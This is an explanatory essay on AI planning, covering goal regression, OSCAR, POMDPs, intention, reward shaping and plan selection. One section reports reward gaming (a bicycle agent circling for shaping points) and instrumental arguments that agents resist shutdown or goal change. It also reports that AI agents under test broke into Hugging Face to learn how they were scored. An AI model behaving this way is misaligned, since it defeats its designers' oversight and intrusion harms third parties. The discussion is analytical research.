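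The estimates can be wrong. In the robot's relaxed problem, the gripper still counts as empty after the robot takes the key, so the robot never has to put the key down. The estimate is four steps, but the real plan has five. FF can still use the estimate because it only has to guide the search, and FF checks each action against the real problem.

Another advantage of forward search is that the planner always has a complete description of the state it has reached. A backward planner has only a list of conditions that must be true, and may spend a long time on a list that no sequence of actions could achieve, such as A on B while B is on A. FF was the most successful automatic planner at the international planning competition in 2000.

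Backward reasoning soon returned in the form of *landmarks*, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. If the only medicine box is in cupboard A, then "A is open" is a landmark. If cupboard B also holds a suitable box, "A is open" is no longer a landmark, because the robot could open B instead, but it may still be a subgoal of the plan the robot chooses. "The key is in the gripper" is a landmark in both cases, since the same key opens both cupboards.

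Planners can find many landmarks by working backwards. If every action that could achieve a landmark has the same precondition, that precondition is a landmark too, unless it was true from the start. A planner can also delete every action that achieves some fact, and if the relaxed problem then has no solution, the fact is a landmark. This test is quick but misses some landmarks, and Hoffmann, Julie Porteous and Laura Sebastia showed in 2004 that finding them all is as hard as planning.

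Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal's planner LAMA searches forward, but gives priority to states that leave fewer landmarks to reach. It won the 2008 competition for planners that don't have to find the best plan. Backward search is no longer the main method, but working out what a goal requires is still a good way to guide forward search.

### Computing plans or reasoning to them

The first AI planner, which Cordell Green built in 1969, proved logically that its plans would work. Nearly all later planners have instead run a search algorithm on a fixed description of the problem. Pollock blames this largely on the frame problem, which led people to work out the effects of actions by hand and write them into STRIPS descriptions.

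Pollock thinks that an agent in the real world must return to planning by reasoning. He argues that fast planners depend on the *closed-world assumption* that any fact not listed as true is false. His examples from around 2000 include Graphplan and Satplan, which he says need a complete description of what objects exist and what their properties are. The largest world that one such program could handle reportedly had about 53 facts that could change, which he calls impressive in some ways but "very depressing if one wants to do real-world planning". Forward planners have since solved problems with many thousands of facts, but they too usually start with a complete description of the initial state.

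He also argues that an agent has to alternate between planning and forming beliefs, because the plan determines which questions matter. Someone planning to make a peanut butter sandwich may discover halfway through planning that they don't know where the peanut butter is, and they couldn't easily have settled all such questions beforehand.

Pollock supports this with a theorem about interference. Suppose an agent must reason out what its actions do, in a logic where a program can list all the true planning-conditionals but can't always determine that a given one is false. Before merging two plans, a cautious planner would try to show that no step of one undoes something the other needs. This means showing that certain planning-conditionals are false, and the attempt may never finish. Pollock proves that in this situation no program can list exactly the correct pairs of problems and plans.

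OSCAR avoids the difficulty by reasoning defeasibly. When it has a plan for each part of a goal, it concludes that the merged plan will work, and then looks for interference between the parts. Any interference it finds defeats the conclusion, so OSCAR withdraws the conclusion and tries to repair the plan. If OSCAR has to act before it has finished looking, it acts on the plan it has. Pollock therefore treats constructing plans as epistemic work. Whether a plan would achieve a goal is a question of fact, and OSCAR answers it with the same reasoner it uses for other questions of fact.

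*Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (Pollock, 1998) describes OSCAR, an experimental planner built in this way. Pollock later wrote that it was "not particularly impressive" and roughly equivalent to UCPOP, on which he had modelled it. It was about ten times slower than a comparable search algorithm. But Pollock reports that it solved the "flat tire problem", a test devised by Stuart Russell that UCPOP could not solve. Its effective branching factor was 1.02, which means that it explored very little besides the solution. He suggests that OSCAR and Graphplan both succeed because they first build a map of what could be relevant and then use it to guide the search for a plan. The time needed to build the map grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while the search can take exponentially long. In practice, building the map often takes at least as long as the search.

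That result is encouraging, but it covers only one problem. Pollock concedes that goal-regression planners don't seem able to solve very difficult problems, though he thinks it is partly unfair to compare them with planners that make the closed-world assumption. He hopes that knowing how likely and how valuable outcomes are will help an agent decide where to search. He was still working on a planner that uses this information when he wrote this.

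The theorem also supports a weaker conclusion than Pollock draws from it. He notes that it doesn't apply to a planner with a fixed, finite list of action descriptions. An agent could use defeasible reasoning to decide what it currently believes about its actions, pass a finite list of those beliefs to a fast planner, and rerun the planner whenever a relevant belief changes. The whole process would never be completely finished, as Pollock requires, but each search would be an ordinary computation.

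Pollock replies that starting again wastes work, and that it would be better to record which beliefs each part of the plan relies on and repair only the parts affected by a change. This is sensible when changes are small, but Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler showed in 1995 that repairing a plan is not generally easier than making a new one, and can be harder if the agent must keep as much of the old plan as possible. If the fast planner takes a second and the reasoner takes an hour, starting again will usually be quicker. Pollock's case is strongest when the hard part is finding out what actions do, and weakest when the agent already knows this and the difficulty is in combining many actions.

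### Planning with unknown facts

Planning researchers had also begun to relax the closed-world assumption. In the 1990s, Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Weld gave software agents *local* closed-world knowledge. An agent that has just listed the files in a directory knows there are no others there, but assumes nothing about the rest of the computer. Their planner, a descendant of UCPOP, could include steps to gather information and carry them out before the rest of the plan was complete. This is close to what Pollock wanted for the peanut butter.

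*Contingent planners* keep track of every state the world might be in and produce plans that branch depending on what the agent observes. Suppose the hospital robot doesn't know whether the box is in cupboard A or B, but has a scanner that is never wrong. The planner starts with two possible worlds, one for each location. No fixed choice of cupboard succeeds in both, but the robot can take the key, scan, and open the cupboard the scanner indicates. Several contingent planners, such as Hoffmann and Ronen Brafman's Contingent-FF, search forward using estimates from relaxed problems. Pollock's claim that high-performance planners invariably need the closed-world assumption is therefore too strong.

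However, unknown facts make planning much harder. Twenty independent yes-or-no unknowns produce 1,048,576 possible worlds. Planners can often represent these compactly instead of listing them, but Jussi Rintanen proved in 2004 that in the worst case the time required grows as an exponential of an exponential.

A planner that only distinguishes possible from impossible worlds also can't use the robot's actual scanner, which is right 80% of the time. After the scanner reads "A", the box may still be in B, so the scan hasn't ruled out either world. The planner needs the probabilities in the robot's belief state to determine that the scan is useful.

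Someone must also specify for a contingent planner which facts are uncertain and what the agent can observe. Pollock doubts that anyone can list these in advance, though his own planner at that time couldn't make branching plans at all. In his example, a guest notices a dish of candy and plans to take a piece if the host offers. The guest may simply wait to see whether the host offers, or may treat the offer as a subgoal and try to prompt it by looking fondly at the dish and saying how good the candy looks. The choice depends partly on whether such a remark comes to mind and how well the guest and host know each other.

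The robot's list of two cupboards has a similar weakness. The contingent plan has no branch for the case where someone has taken the box to the laundry. The robot will open the cupboard that the scanner indicates, find it empty, and have to work out where else to look before any planner can help.

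## How a subgoal depends on its goal and on the beliefs behind it

The hospital robot has no use for the key as such. It needs the key because it wants cupboard A open, and because it believes that A is locked and that this key fits the lock. A subgoal always rests on a goal and on a belief that links the two, so the robot should stop trying to get the key in any of these situations:

- Someone has already achieved the goal, for example by bringing the patient the medicine from another ward.
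- The robot has dropped the goal, because a doctor cancelled the prescription.
- The robot no longer holds the belief, because it can see that A is already open.

### Recording what each subgoal is for

If a robot's to-do list contains only "get the key", nothing connects that entry to the prescription, and the robot will fetch the key even when it no longer needs it. The causal links that planners use partly solve this by recording which later step relies on each fact. The robot also needs a record of the beliefs behind each subgoal.

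| Subgoal | Goal it serves | Beliefs that link them |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the gripper | A open | A is locked; the key fits A |
| A open | Box in the gripper | The box is in A |
| Box in the gripper | Box at the bedside | The robot can carry the box |

If the robot finds A unlocked, it no longer has a reason to get the key, but it should still open A. If it learns that the box is in B, it should give up opening A but still get the key, which also opens B. The robot therefore has to check whether a subgoal has any support left before deleting it, which requires a record of every support, not just the first one it found.

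OSCAR keeps a record of roughly this kind, which Pollock calls an *inference graph*. It shows which conclusions each inference starts from and which inferences each defeater attacks. OSCAR reaches its plans by reasoning, so "getting the key is a step towards opening A" is one of the conclusions in the graph. If a porter says that someone changed the locks last week, OSCAR can find and withdraw the conclusions that depended on its belief that the key opens A.

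A subgoal's value also comes from the goal it serves. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that instrumental value depends on what the agent expects to happen later, so adding it up can count the same value more than once. If the delivery is worth 10, having the key, opening A and holding the box are valuable only because they lead to the delivery. A robot that counted 10 for each of them, and another 10 for the delivery, would value one delivery at 40.

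### A test for what an agent is trying to bring about

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this dependence to define intention. In their sense, an agent intends the outcomes that explain why it acts, not a plan it has committed to. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

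In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it.

Formally, let π be the agent's policy (its rule for which action to take in each situation), let π̂ be an alternative policy, and let U be the agent's utility, which measures how good the result is for it. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if, for some π̂,

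E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set would do. The last condition keeps side effects out. Without it, Bob could add Alice's car to the insurance money and the inequality would still hold.

Suppose the robot believes that the box is in A and that A is locked. A delivery has a utility of 10, and the trip to fetch the key reduces utility by 1, so fetching the key has a utility of 9. The robot could instead go straight to A. The key cabinet beeps whenever the robot takes the key.

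| What we guarantee | Utility of going straight to A | Does the robot intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | |
| The cabinet beeps | 0 | No |
| The robot has the key | 10 | Yes |
| A is open | 10 | Yes |
| The box is at the bedside | 10 | Yes |

The test identifies the final goal and the subgoals but excludes the beep. Its result also depends on the robot's beliefs, because all these figures come from the robot's own model of the world. If A is unlocked and the robot doesn't know it, the robot still intends to get the key. Once it finds out, going straight to A has a utility of 10 with nothing guaranteed, so the robot has no reason to get the key.

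The full definition also excludes lucky outcomes. Suppose a video recommendation program scores a point whenever the user keeps watching, and one user falls asleep with the app running. The program gets its point, but Ward and colleagues don't count this as intended, since the user would have "watched" whatever it recommended.

Nobody can directly read a trained system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour, in which an observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it benefits. They told GPT-4, now an old model, to make a user say "banana", and that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then "banana".

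In another of their tests, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence made it obvious what kind of request it was. The test works only if the observer can fix the outcome without changing anything else that matters, which is hard to do in words with a language model.

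### Rewarding the means

People sometimes keep wanting a means after they have forgotten the end it served. John Stuart Mill's example was money, which many people come to want for itself. A designer can cause the same thing in a machine by rewarding a subgoal directly.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used it to teach a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A beginner rarely reaches a distant goal by accident, so they also rewarded the program for getting closer. They didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

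The program can earn more points by circling than by riding to the goal. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and each metre of progress earns 1 point. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A circle 40 metres across takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then 40 metres back, which earns 40 points a lap. After 25 laps the program has earned as much as it would by riding to the goal, and it can keep going. Getting closer was useful only because the program would then stay closer, but the reward did not depend on that.

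Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a number for each state that says how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives immediately. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

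[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every middle term is added once and subtracted once, so the sum *telescopes*, leaving only the first and last terms. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever the task ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γᵀ approaches zero and the total approaches the same value. The agent can't change where it started, so its actions don't affect the total, and whichever policy was best without the bonus is still best with it.

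For example, put the robot three steps from the bedside, let Φ be minus the number of steps left, and set γ to 0.9.

| Steps left along the route | Bonus at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 3 |

Going back and forth gains nothing. The direct route is still better, because the reward for the delivery itself arrives sooner. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer has to know more about the environment to use one safely.

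Many learning programs keep an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually lead to. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a program that receives the bonus learns in exactly the same way as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential built into its estimates. The potential therefore works as an initial belief about which states lead to the goal, and experience can correct it, whereas the bicycle's bonus gave the program a new goal.

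The theorem covers which policy is best, but not whether a program will find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents that could see only a few squares around them to cross a small grid. With a bonus like the one for the bicycle, which rewarded progress and ignored retreat, no agent learned the task in 20 runs. A potential based on the shortest open path helped agents learn faster when a strip of lava with one gap blocked the way, but a potential based on straight-line distance had no clear benefit.

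The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava early in training. Falling into the lava ends the task, so the potential there has to be zero, while it is negative everywhere else. Halfway across, stepping into the lava gives a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives only about 0.12. These differences cancel out over a whole run, but an agent early in training learns from single steps.

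### When a program learns the means from people

Designers who use a potential know which states are means, but many systems learn what to value from people's choices, and people often choose things as means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps partly by what they lead to, a common method of learning from their choices rewards each state for what is expected to follow it as well as for itself.

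Even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. In one example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, say 1%, of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can go to the final goal, with a reward of, say, 100, and then back to the common state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the agent has learned a reward of 5 for the intermediate state instead of −1. By this mistaken measure, completing rounds gives about 1.03 per step and staying in the intermediate state gives 5, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

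A potential of 5 for the intermediate state would not have had this effect, because the agent would gain about 5 on arriving, lose about 5 on leaving, and get almost nothing for staying. The example depends on a final goal that the agent can reach only rarely and a means that it can keep indefinitely. Many real tasks are less prone to this problem, but money and influence are fairly good examples of such a means.

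### Are subgoals a different kind of goal?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that subgoals differ in kind from final goals, and are much safer. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to bake one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, a ruined oven doesn't matter to the agent. But it matters a lot while the agent is out getting cocoa powder, because the agent still needs the oven to bake the cake. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore comes with an unstated condition that the agent not spoil the rest of the plan.

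They then imagine a chef who bakes the cake for the sake of a restaurant. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow and shares the kitchen with other chefs, so it makes sense to leave clean plates and free counters, and to put the eggs back where the others can find them. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior resembles *corrigibility*, a term in AI safety for a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They suggest building an agent whose only goals are subgoals like this chef's, with no final goal above them. They support the idea with examples and research proposals, not results.

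They are right that a subgoal gives an agent no reason to wreck the rest of its plan. But the robot that took the key and then couldn't lift the box had a good subgoal, and it still needed a planner that checked for threats to notice the conflict. The restraint also seems to come from having other things to protect, whether or not they are means. The cake-baker is dangerous because a cake is its only final goal, whereas someone whose final goals also include a working kitchen will look after the oven.

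Max Harms objects that the chefs cooperate because they all work for the same restaurant. Any two agents that know they share a goal will want to make their actions easy to follow, but the chef has no such reason to be considerate to a stranger. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this gap and hope to close it by having the agent respect subgoals that are useful to nearly everyone. But working out which subgoals are useful requires deciding whose goals count, which brings final goals back in. Aristotle had a more basic worry that our desire is empty if we choose everything for the sake of something else.

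A considerate agent may still resist correction. Its subgoals lapse when its own beliefs or goals change. If the manager tells the chef to stop baking, but the chef is convinced that the restaurant needs the cake, the chef's goal gives it a reason to carry on. *Simplifying Corrigibility* similarly accepts that most of the traits people want from a corrigible system could arise naturally, but makes an exception for not resisting modification. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goals, and proposes deliberately converting a goal into a version under which the AI accepts such changes. That looks safer than relying on subgoals to make an agent accept correction.

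### Subgoals that serve many goals

Some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently capable goal-seeking system would tend to acquire resources, protect itself and preserve its goals unless its designers prevented this. In his argument, the system doesn't need to value these things for their own sake. For example, a robot whose only goal is to deliver medicine has a reason to keep its battery charged and avoid being switched off, because it can't make deliveries without power or while it is off.

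Getting information is another such subgoal. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A report by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. METR cautions that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

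Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of part of Omohundro's argument in 2021. Suppose, for example, that a robot can end up switched off or in any of three other states, and we choose its goal by giving each of the four states a random value from the same distribution. Being switched off is then the best outcome for a quarter of the possible goals, and for the other three quarters the robot does better by staying on. With 99 other states, staying on is better for 99% of the possible goals. The theorem covers more complicated environments in which one choice similarly leaves more options open than another.

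These results assume an agent that acts optimally in an environment it fully knows. They also count possible goals, but training does not pick goals at random. If designers train a robot to stop when asked, the proportion of all conceivable goals that favour staying on is little evidence about that robot. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), found that even randomly chosen desires favour leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires and keeping more choices open. He concludes that this is at best weak support for the fear that superintelligent machines would be catastrophic by default.

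Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argued in 2025 that goal preservation doesn't belong on Omohundro's list, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. This seems right about an agent whose goal has already changed. But a delivery robot deciding today whether to allow its goal to be changed tomorrow will judge the change by today's goal. If it predicts that the change will lead to fewer deliveries, it has a reason to prevent it.

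Like the reason for any other subgoal, the robot's reason to stay switched on depends on a belief. If the robot believes a replacement would deliver the medicine just as well, its goal gives it no reason to stay on.

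## Choosing which goals and plans to adopt

The hospital robot may know how to deliver a medicine box, recharge its battery and carry linen to the laundry, but not have time to do all three. It constructs plans by goal regression, but constructing a plan doesn't commit it to carrying the plan out. To decide which goals to pursue and which plans to adopt, it also needs some way of valuing results.

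### Where goals come from

Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, defines a goal as a kind of situation that the agent values and believes will not, or might not, come about unless it intervenes. New beliefs can therefore produce new goals. Pollock's example in *Against Optimality* is a planetary rover that notices an approaching sandstorm and adopts the goal of finding shelter. The rover is disposed to form a new goal like this whenever a storm approaches. If it instead had a permanent goal of never being out in a sandstorm, a single failure would make that goal unattainable forever, and the rover would have no reason to shelter from the next storm.

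The values behind these goals come from how much the agent likes its situation. Pollock describes a woman who longs to travel abroad. When she can finally afford it, the flights bore her and she hates the food, but for years she still tells people that she likes foreign travel. Her desire to travel and her general liking for it are both open to criticism, because neither matches how she feels while travelling. Pollock calls this feeling *situation-liking* and makes it the final standard in his account, with the correction that what counts is how much the agent would like its situation if it knew the truth. A physicist in a machine that made him believe he had found a unified theory might like his situation very much, but only because he was wrong about it.

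A designer can build in a dislike of hunger or pain, but can't easily build in a liking for democracy, because the agent must first learn what democracy is. Pollock thinks conditioning has to connect learned ideas like this to the agent's built-in likes and dislikes, and admits that it is a crude mechanism.

The agent also needs a compact way to store its values. Pollock calculates that if 150 simple features of a situation matter to the agent, a ranking of all the relevant combinations would have at least 2³⁰⁰ entries. If the agent instead stores values for individual features and adds them up, it needs only about 300 numbers. It can record exceptions separately, such as a bowl of vanilla ice cream being worth less straight after a dill pickle.

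In a Markov decision process, the designer instead supplies a fixed *reward function*, which gives a number for each state or action, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Pollock points out that such an agent has no use for goals. It can still respond to the sandstorm. If damage has a large negative reward, the best policy is to head for shelter when a storm approaches, so the rover's new goal is compatible with fixed values. Pollock gives agents goals mainly because they can't evaluate every possible course of action, and a goal gives them a place to start looking. A deeper difference between his account and a fixed reward function is that his account lets experience change what the agent likes.

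Other systems generate goals when their expectations fail. In 2010, Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha described ARTUE, which they tested in a naval simulation. When ARTUE's observations differ from what its plan predicted, it looks for an explanation, forms a new goal if the explanation calls for one, and decides which of its goals to pursue. A hospital robot built this way might find water in a corridor, conclude that a pipe has burst, and adopt the goal of telling someone. The designer would still have to supply the rule that burst pipes are worth reporting.

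An agent that waits for a goal to arise before planning for it may be too late. Pollock gives the example of someone walking in tiger country who takes a gun, although no tiger has appeared and the walker does not yet have the goal of escaping from one. He proposes multiplying the value the goal would have by the probability that it will arise. If escaping would be worth 1,000 and there is a 1% chance of meeting a tiger, the walker can plan as though the goal were worth 10.

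### Hitchcock's three complaints

Hitchcock considers Pollock's model better than older models that contain only beliefs and desires, or beliefs, desires and intentions, partly because it allows a person to criticise their own desires, and partly because liking a situation, in Pollock's sense, is broader than getting pleasure from it. John Stuart Mill said he would rather be Socrates dissatisfied than a satisfied pig, and an agent with Pollock's likings can share that preference. Hitchcock also approves of the model's quick, inflexible responses, such as pulling a hand away from a flame, which careful reasoning can override when there is time.

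Hitchcock is less sure that people's likings can be measured on a numerical scale. People can often tell whether one difference in liking is bigger than another, but Pollock needs further assumptions to turn such comparisons into numbers that an agent can add and multiply.

His three main complaints are about how the model treats other people. It is *solipsistic* because it doesn't provide for talking with other agents. It is *egoistic* because its whole purpose is to make the world more to the agent's liking. It is *unsocial* because the agent can't belong to a group that makes decisions together, such as a family or a country.

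The first complaint is the easiest to answer. OSCAR can treat what a colleague says as evidence, and asking a librarian a question can be a step in a plan. But the model doesn't include discussions in which two agents give each other reasons and change their minds.

The complaint about egoism is more serious. Pollock's agent can care about others, just as most parents like a situation better when their baby is well. But if a parent doesn't care whether the baby is ill, the model doesn't treat this as a fault, and Hitchcock says that morally such an agent is "a monster". Pollock could reply that he is describing rationality, not morality. That reply is fair as philosophy but doesn't much help someone building the agent, because conditioning could give it almost any likings and the model has no moral standard for rejecting them.

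Giving the agent kinder likings would not fully answer the third complaint either. A committee member may have to carry out a decision that she voted against and still dislikes.

### What a plan is worth

The usual measure of a plan is its *expected value*. The agent multiplies the value of each goal by the probability that the plan will achieve it, adds up the results, and subtracts the expected cost:

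EV(plan) = Σ P(goal | plan) × V(goal) − expected cost.

Suppose again that a delivery is worth 10 and that fetching the key is worth −1. Fetching the key and opening cupboard A is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, while fetching it and opening B is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Side effects also count. If opening A had a one-in-four chance of setting off an alarm, and the alarm were worth −4, the first plan would be worth only 4. Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, also counts *opportunity costs*, which arise when carrying out one plan makes another harder or impossible.

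These costs mean that an agent can't simply give each plan a score and adopt the one with the highest. Suppose the robot has 10 units of charge left and three plans, with these values after ordinary costs:

| Plan | Charge needed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Move a bed | 6 | 9 |
| Collect blood samples | 5 | 7 |
| Carry linen | 5 | 6 |

Moving the bed is the best single plan, but it doesn't leave enough charge for either of the others. The samples and the linen together are worth 13. In Pollock's own example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Taking both at once may be better than taking only the gold, even though it could damage the springs. If there is time for two trips, taking them separately may be better still.

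Pollock shows that an agent that chooses by comparing larger plans can nearly always find a better plan than the one it is considering. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivery to office 1 is worth 5, delivery to office 2 is worth 4, and recharging is worth 3. Going to office 2 and then recharging is worth 7, which is more than going to office 1 alone. Going to office 1 and then recharging is worth 8, and the robot could add more errands to either plan. If the robot may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it will never adopt any.

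Pollock's solution is to evaluate everything the agent has decided to do as one *master plan*, M. The agent should make a change C if the change raises the expected value of the master plan:

EV(M with change C) − EV(M) > 0.

Suppose the robot has already adopted the plan to move the bed. Replacing that plan with the samples plan alone lowers the master plan's value by 2, and replacing it with the linen plan alone lowers the value by 3. Replacing it with both raises the value by 4, so the robot should make that change. For this reason, Pollock allows changes that add and drop several plans at once.

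The rule doesn't specify which changes the agent should consider. An agent with 300 small plans could combine them in 2³⁰⁰ ways. Pollock suggests that the agent construct one new plan at a time and assume that the plan's value adds to the value of the rest. The agent then looks for interference and tries to repair it. This is practical, but it could miss the best change in the battery example, because neither new plan is an improvement without the other.

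### Planning over belief states

So far the robot has chosen between fixed sequences of actions. *Planning and Control in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes these *open-loop* plans from *closed-loop* plans, in which the next action depends on what the agent observes. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the best closed-loop plan depends only on the agent's belief state. The *Bellman equation* defines the value of a belief state b:

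V(b) = maxₐ [R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o|b, a) V(b′)].

For each action a, the agent adds the immediate reward it expects, R(b, a), to the average value of its possible next belief states, multiplied by the discount factor γ. Each possible observation o leads to one next belief state b′, which the agent calculates with the belief update described earlier. The value of b is the total for the best action.

Suppose the robot already has the key, each scan subtracts 0.5 from its total reward, and there is time for at most two scans. The robot does not discount rewards, and the scanner's errors are independent. The robot works backwards, starting with what it should do after one scan.

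| First reading | Probability of A | Open now | Scan again, then open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.857 | 8.57 | 8.07 |
| "B" | 0.273 | 7.27 | 7.50 |

After reading "A", the robot should open A immediately, because even if a second scan read "B", the probability of A would only fall back to 0.6 and the robot would still open A. After reading "B", it should scan again, because a reading of "A" would change its choice. Scanning first therefore has an expected value of 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.50 − 0.5 = 7.6, compared with 6 for opening A without scanning.

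This calculation was short because only a few belief states could arise. In general there are infinitely many, since a probability can be any number from 0 to 1. Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik showed in 1973 that when the number of steps is fixed, a program doesn't have to treat each belief state separately. It can instead compare a finite list of closed-loop plans and find which is best for each belief state. But the list can grow very quickly. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 plans of one step, 27 of two steps, 2,187 of three steps and more than 14 million of four steps. Programs can discard many of these plans, but sometimes too many remain to compare.

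Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving POMDPs with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that if the number of steps is unlimited, no program can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

### Three hundred slippery blocks

Pollock's puzzle with the greasy blocks generalises the "slippery gripper" problem from Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld's *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (1994). Pollock meant it to show that people can easily solve problems that defeat such methods. The best plan is to push each of the 300 buttons once, which removes the 150 clean blocks and on average 15 of the 150 greasy ones. At $100 a block and $2 a push, the expected profit is 165 × $100 − 300 × $2 = $15,900.

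No plan does better. The first push on a block has at least a 10% chance of removing it, whether or not the block is greasy. Pushing the same block again has at most a 10% chance, because a block that is still there must be greasy. There are as many turns as blocks, so every repeated push uses a turn that could have gone to a first push on another block, which is at least as likely to work. Looking at the table costs $1 and can't make a repeated push the better choice.

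In *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, Pollock describes the puzzle as a POMDP with 599 steps and 2⁶⁰⁰ possible states. He says the player could reach more than 10⁷⁴⁴ belief states. That figure is too high because it allows for up to 300 pushes on every block, when there are only 300 pushes in total. But even if the player never looks, there are more than 10¹⁷⁹ ways to distribute the pushes, so no computer could list all the belief states.

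That makes a complete table of what to do impossible, but nine numbers are still enough to describe the problem if the blocks don't affect one another, as explained earlier. Pollock's stronger case is the version in which *exactly* half the blocks are greasy. The blocks are then not independent, because each greasy block the player discovers makes the others more likely to be clean. He argues that a Bayesian network for this version would need 2³⁰⁰ probabilities. He also says that grease affects whether a block stays on the table, and a block's staying there is evidence about grease, so including grease would create a loop, which these networks don't allow.

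Neither argument works. An agent can reason in both directions even when a network's arrows run only from causes to effects. For example, the box's location affects the scanner's reading, and the reading tells the robot about the location. A designer can also represent "exactly half" with a running count. If k of the first i blocks are greasy, the next one is greasy with probability (150 − k)/(300 − i). Storing all these probabilities would take at most 45,300 numbers, and the formula makes storing them unnecessary. Pollock may well be right that most planners he surveyed could not encode the puzzle, but the number of independent probabilities doesn't explain why. Poole's *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* describes a language that builds uncertainty from independent choices and uses a logic program to work out their consequences. In a language like this, one rule about grease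 could cover every block.

Solving the problem is a separate difficulty. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) surveys methods that include grouping similar states and splitting a problem into independent parts. Pollock objects that grouping would still leave 2³⁰⁰ groups. He argues that splitting fails too, because the best plan for a single block is to push, look, and push again if the block is still there. He is right about a single block, but he ignores that the blocks compete for turns. Suppose a planner charges each single-block plan $20 for every turn it uses. A first push still gains $33 on average, but a repeated push now loses at least $12. Each part then has the same solution, which is to push once and never look. Any price per turn between $8 and $53 gives this result.

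Modern sampling planners avoid listing belief states. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, samples possible states from the agent's current belief, simulates different actions from them, and favours the actions with the best average outcome. It needs only a simulator, which a programmer could write for this puzzle in a few lines of code by randomly choosing which 150 of the 300 blocks are greasy.

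Whether such a planner would find the best plan probably depends on how it plays out the rest of each simulation. With about 300 buttons to choose from and a different set of blocks at nearly every look, it could not search far ahead. If it made later moves at random, luck on those moves could hide the difference between a good first move and a bad one. But if it compared only the immediate results of each push, a hundred simulations per button would easily distinguish a first push, worth $53, from a second push without looking, worth $2.50. It would then push each button once, but unlike the short argument, it would not have proved that this was best.

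Pollock suggests that people solve the puzzle by thinking once about an unspecified block and considering only the situations that their own plan could lead to, but he doesn't claim that POMDP methods could never solve it. His suggestion seems right, and sampling planners also consider only the situations that their plans could lead to.

### Adopting good plans for now

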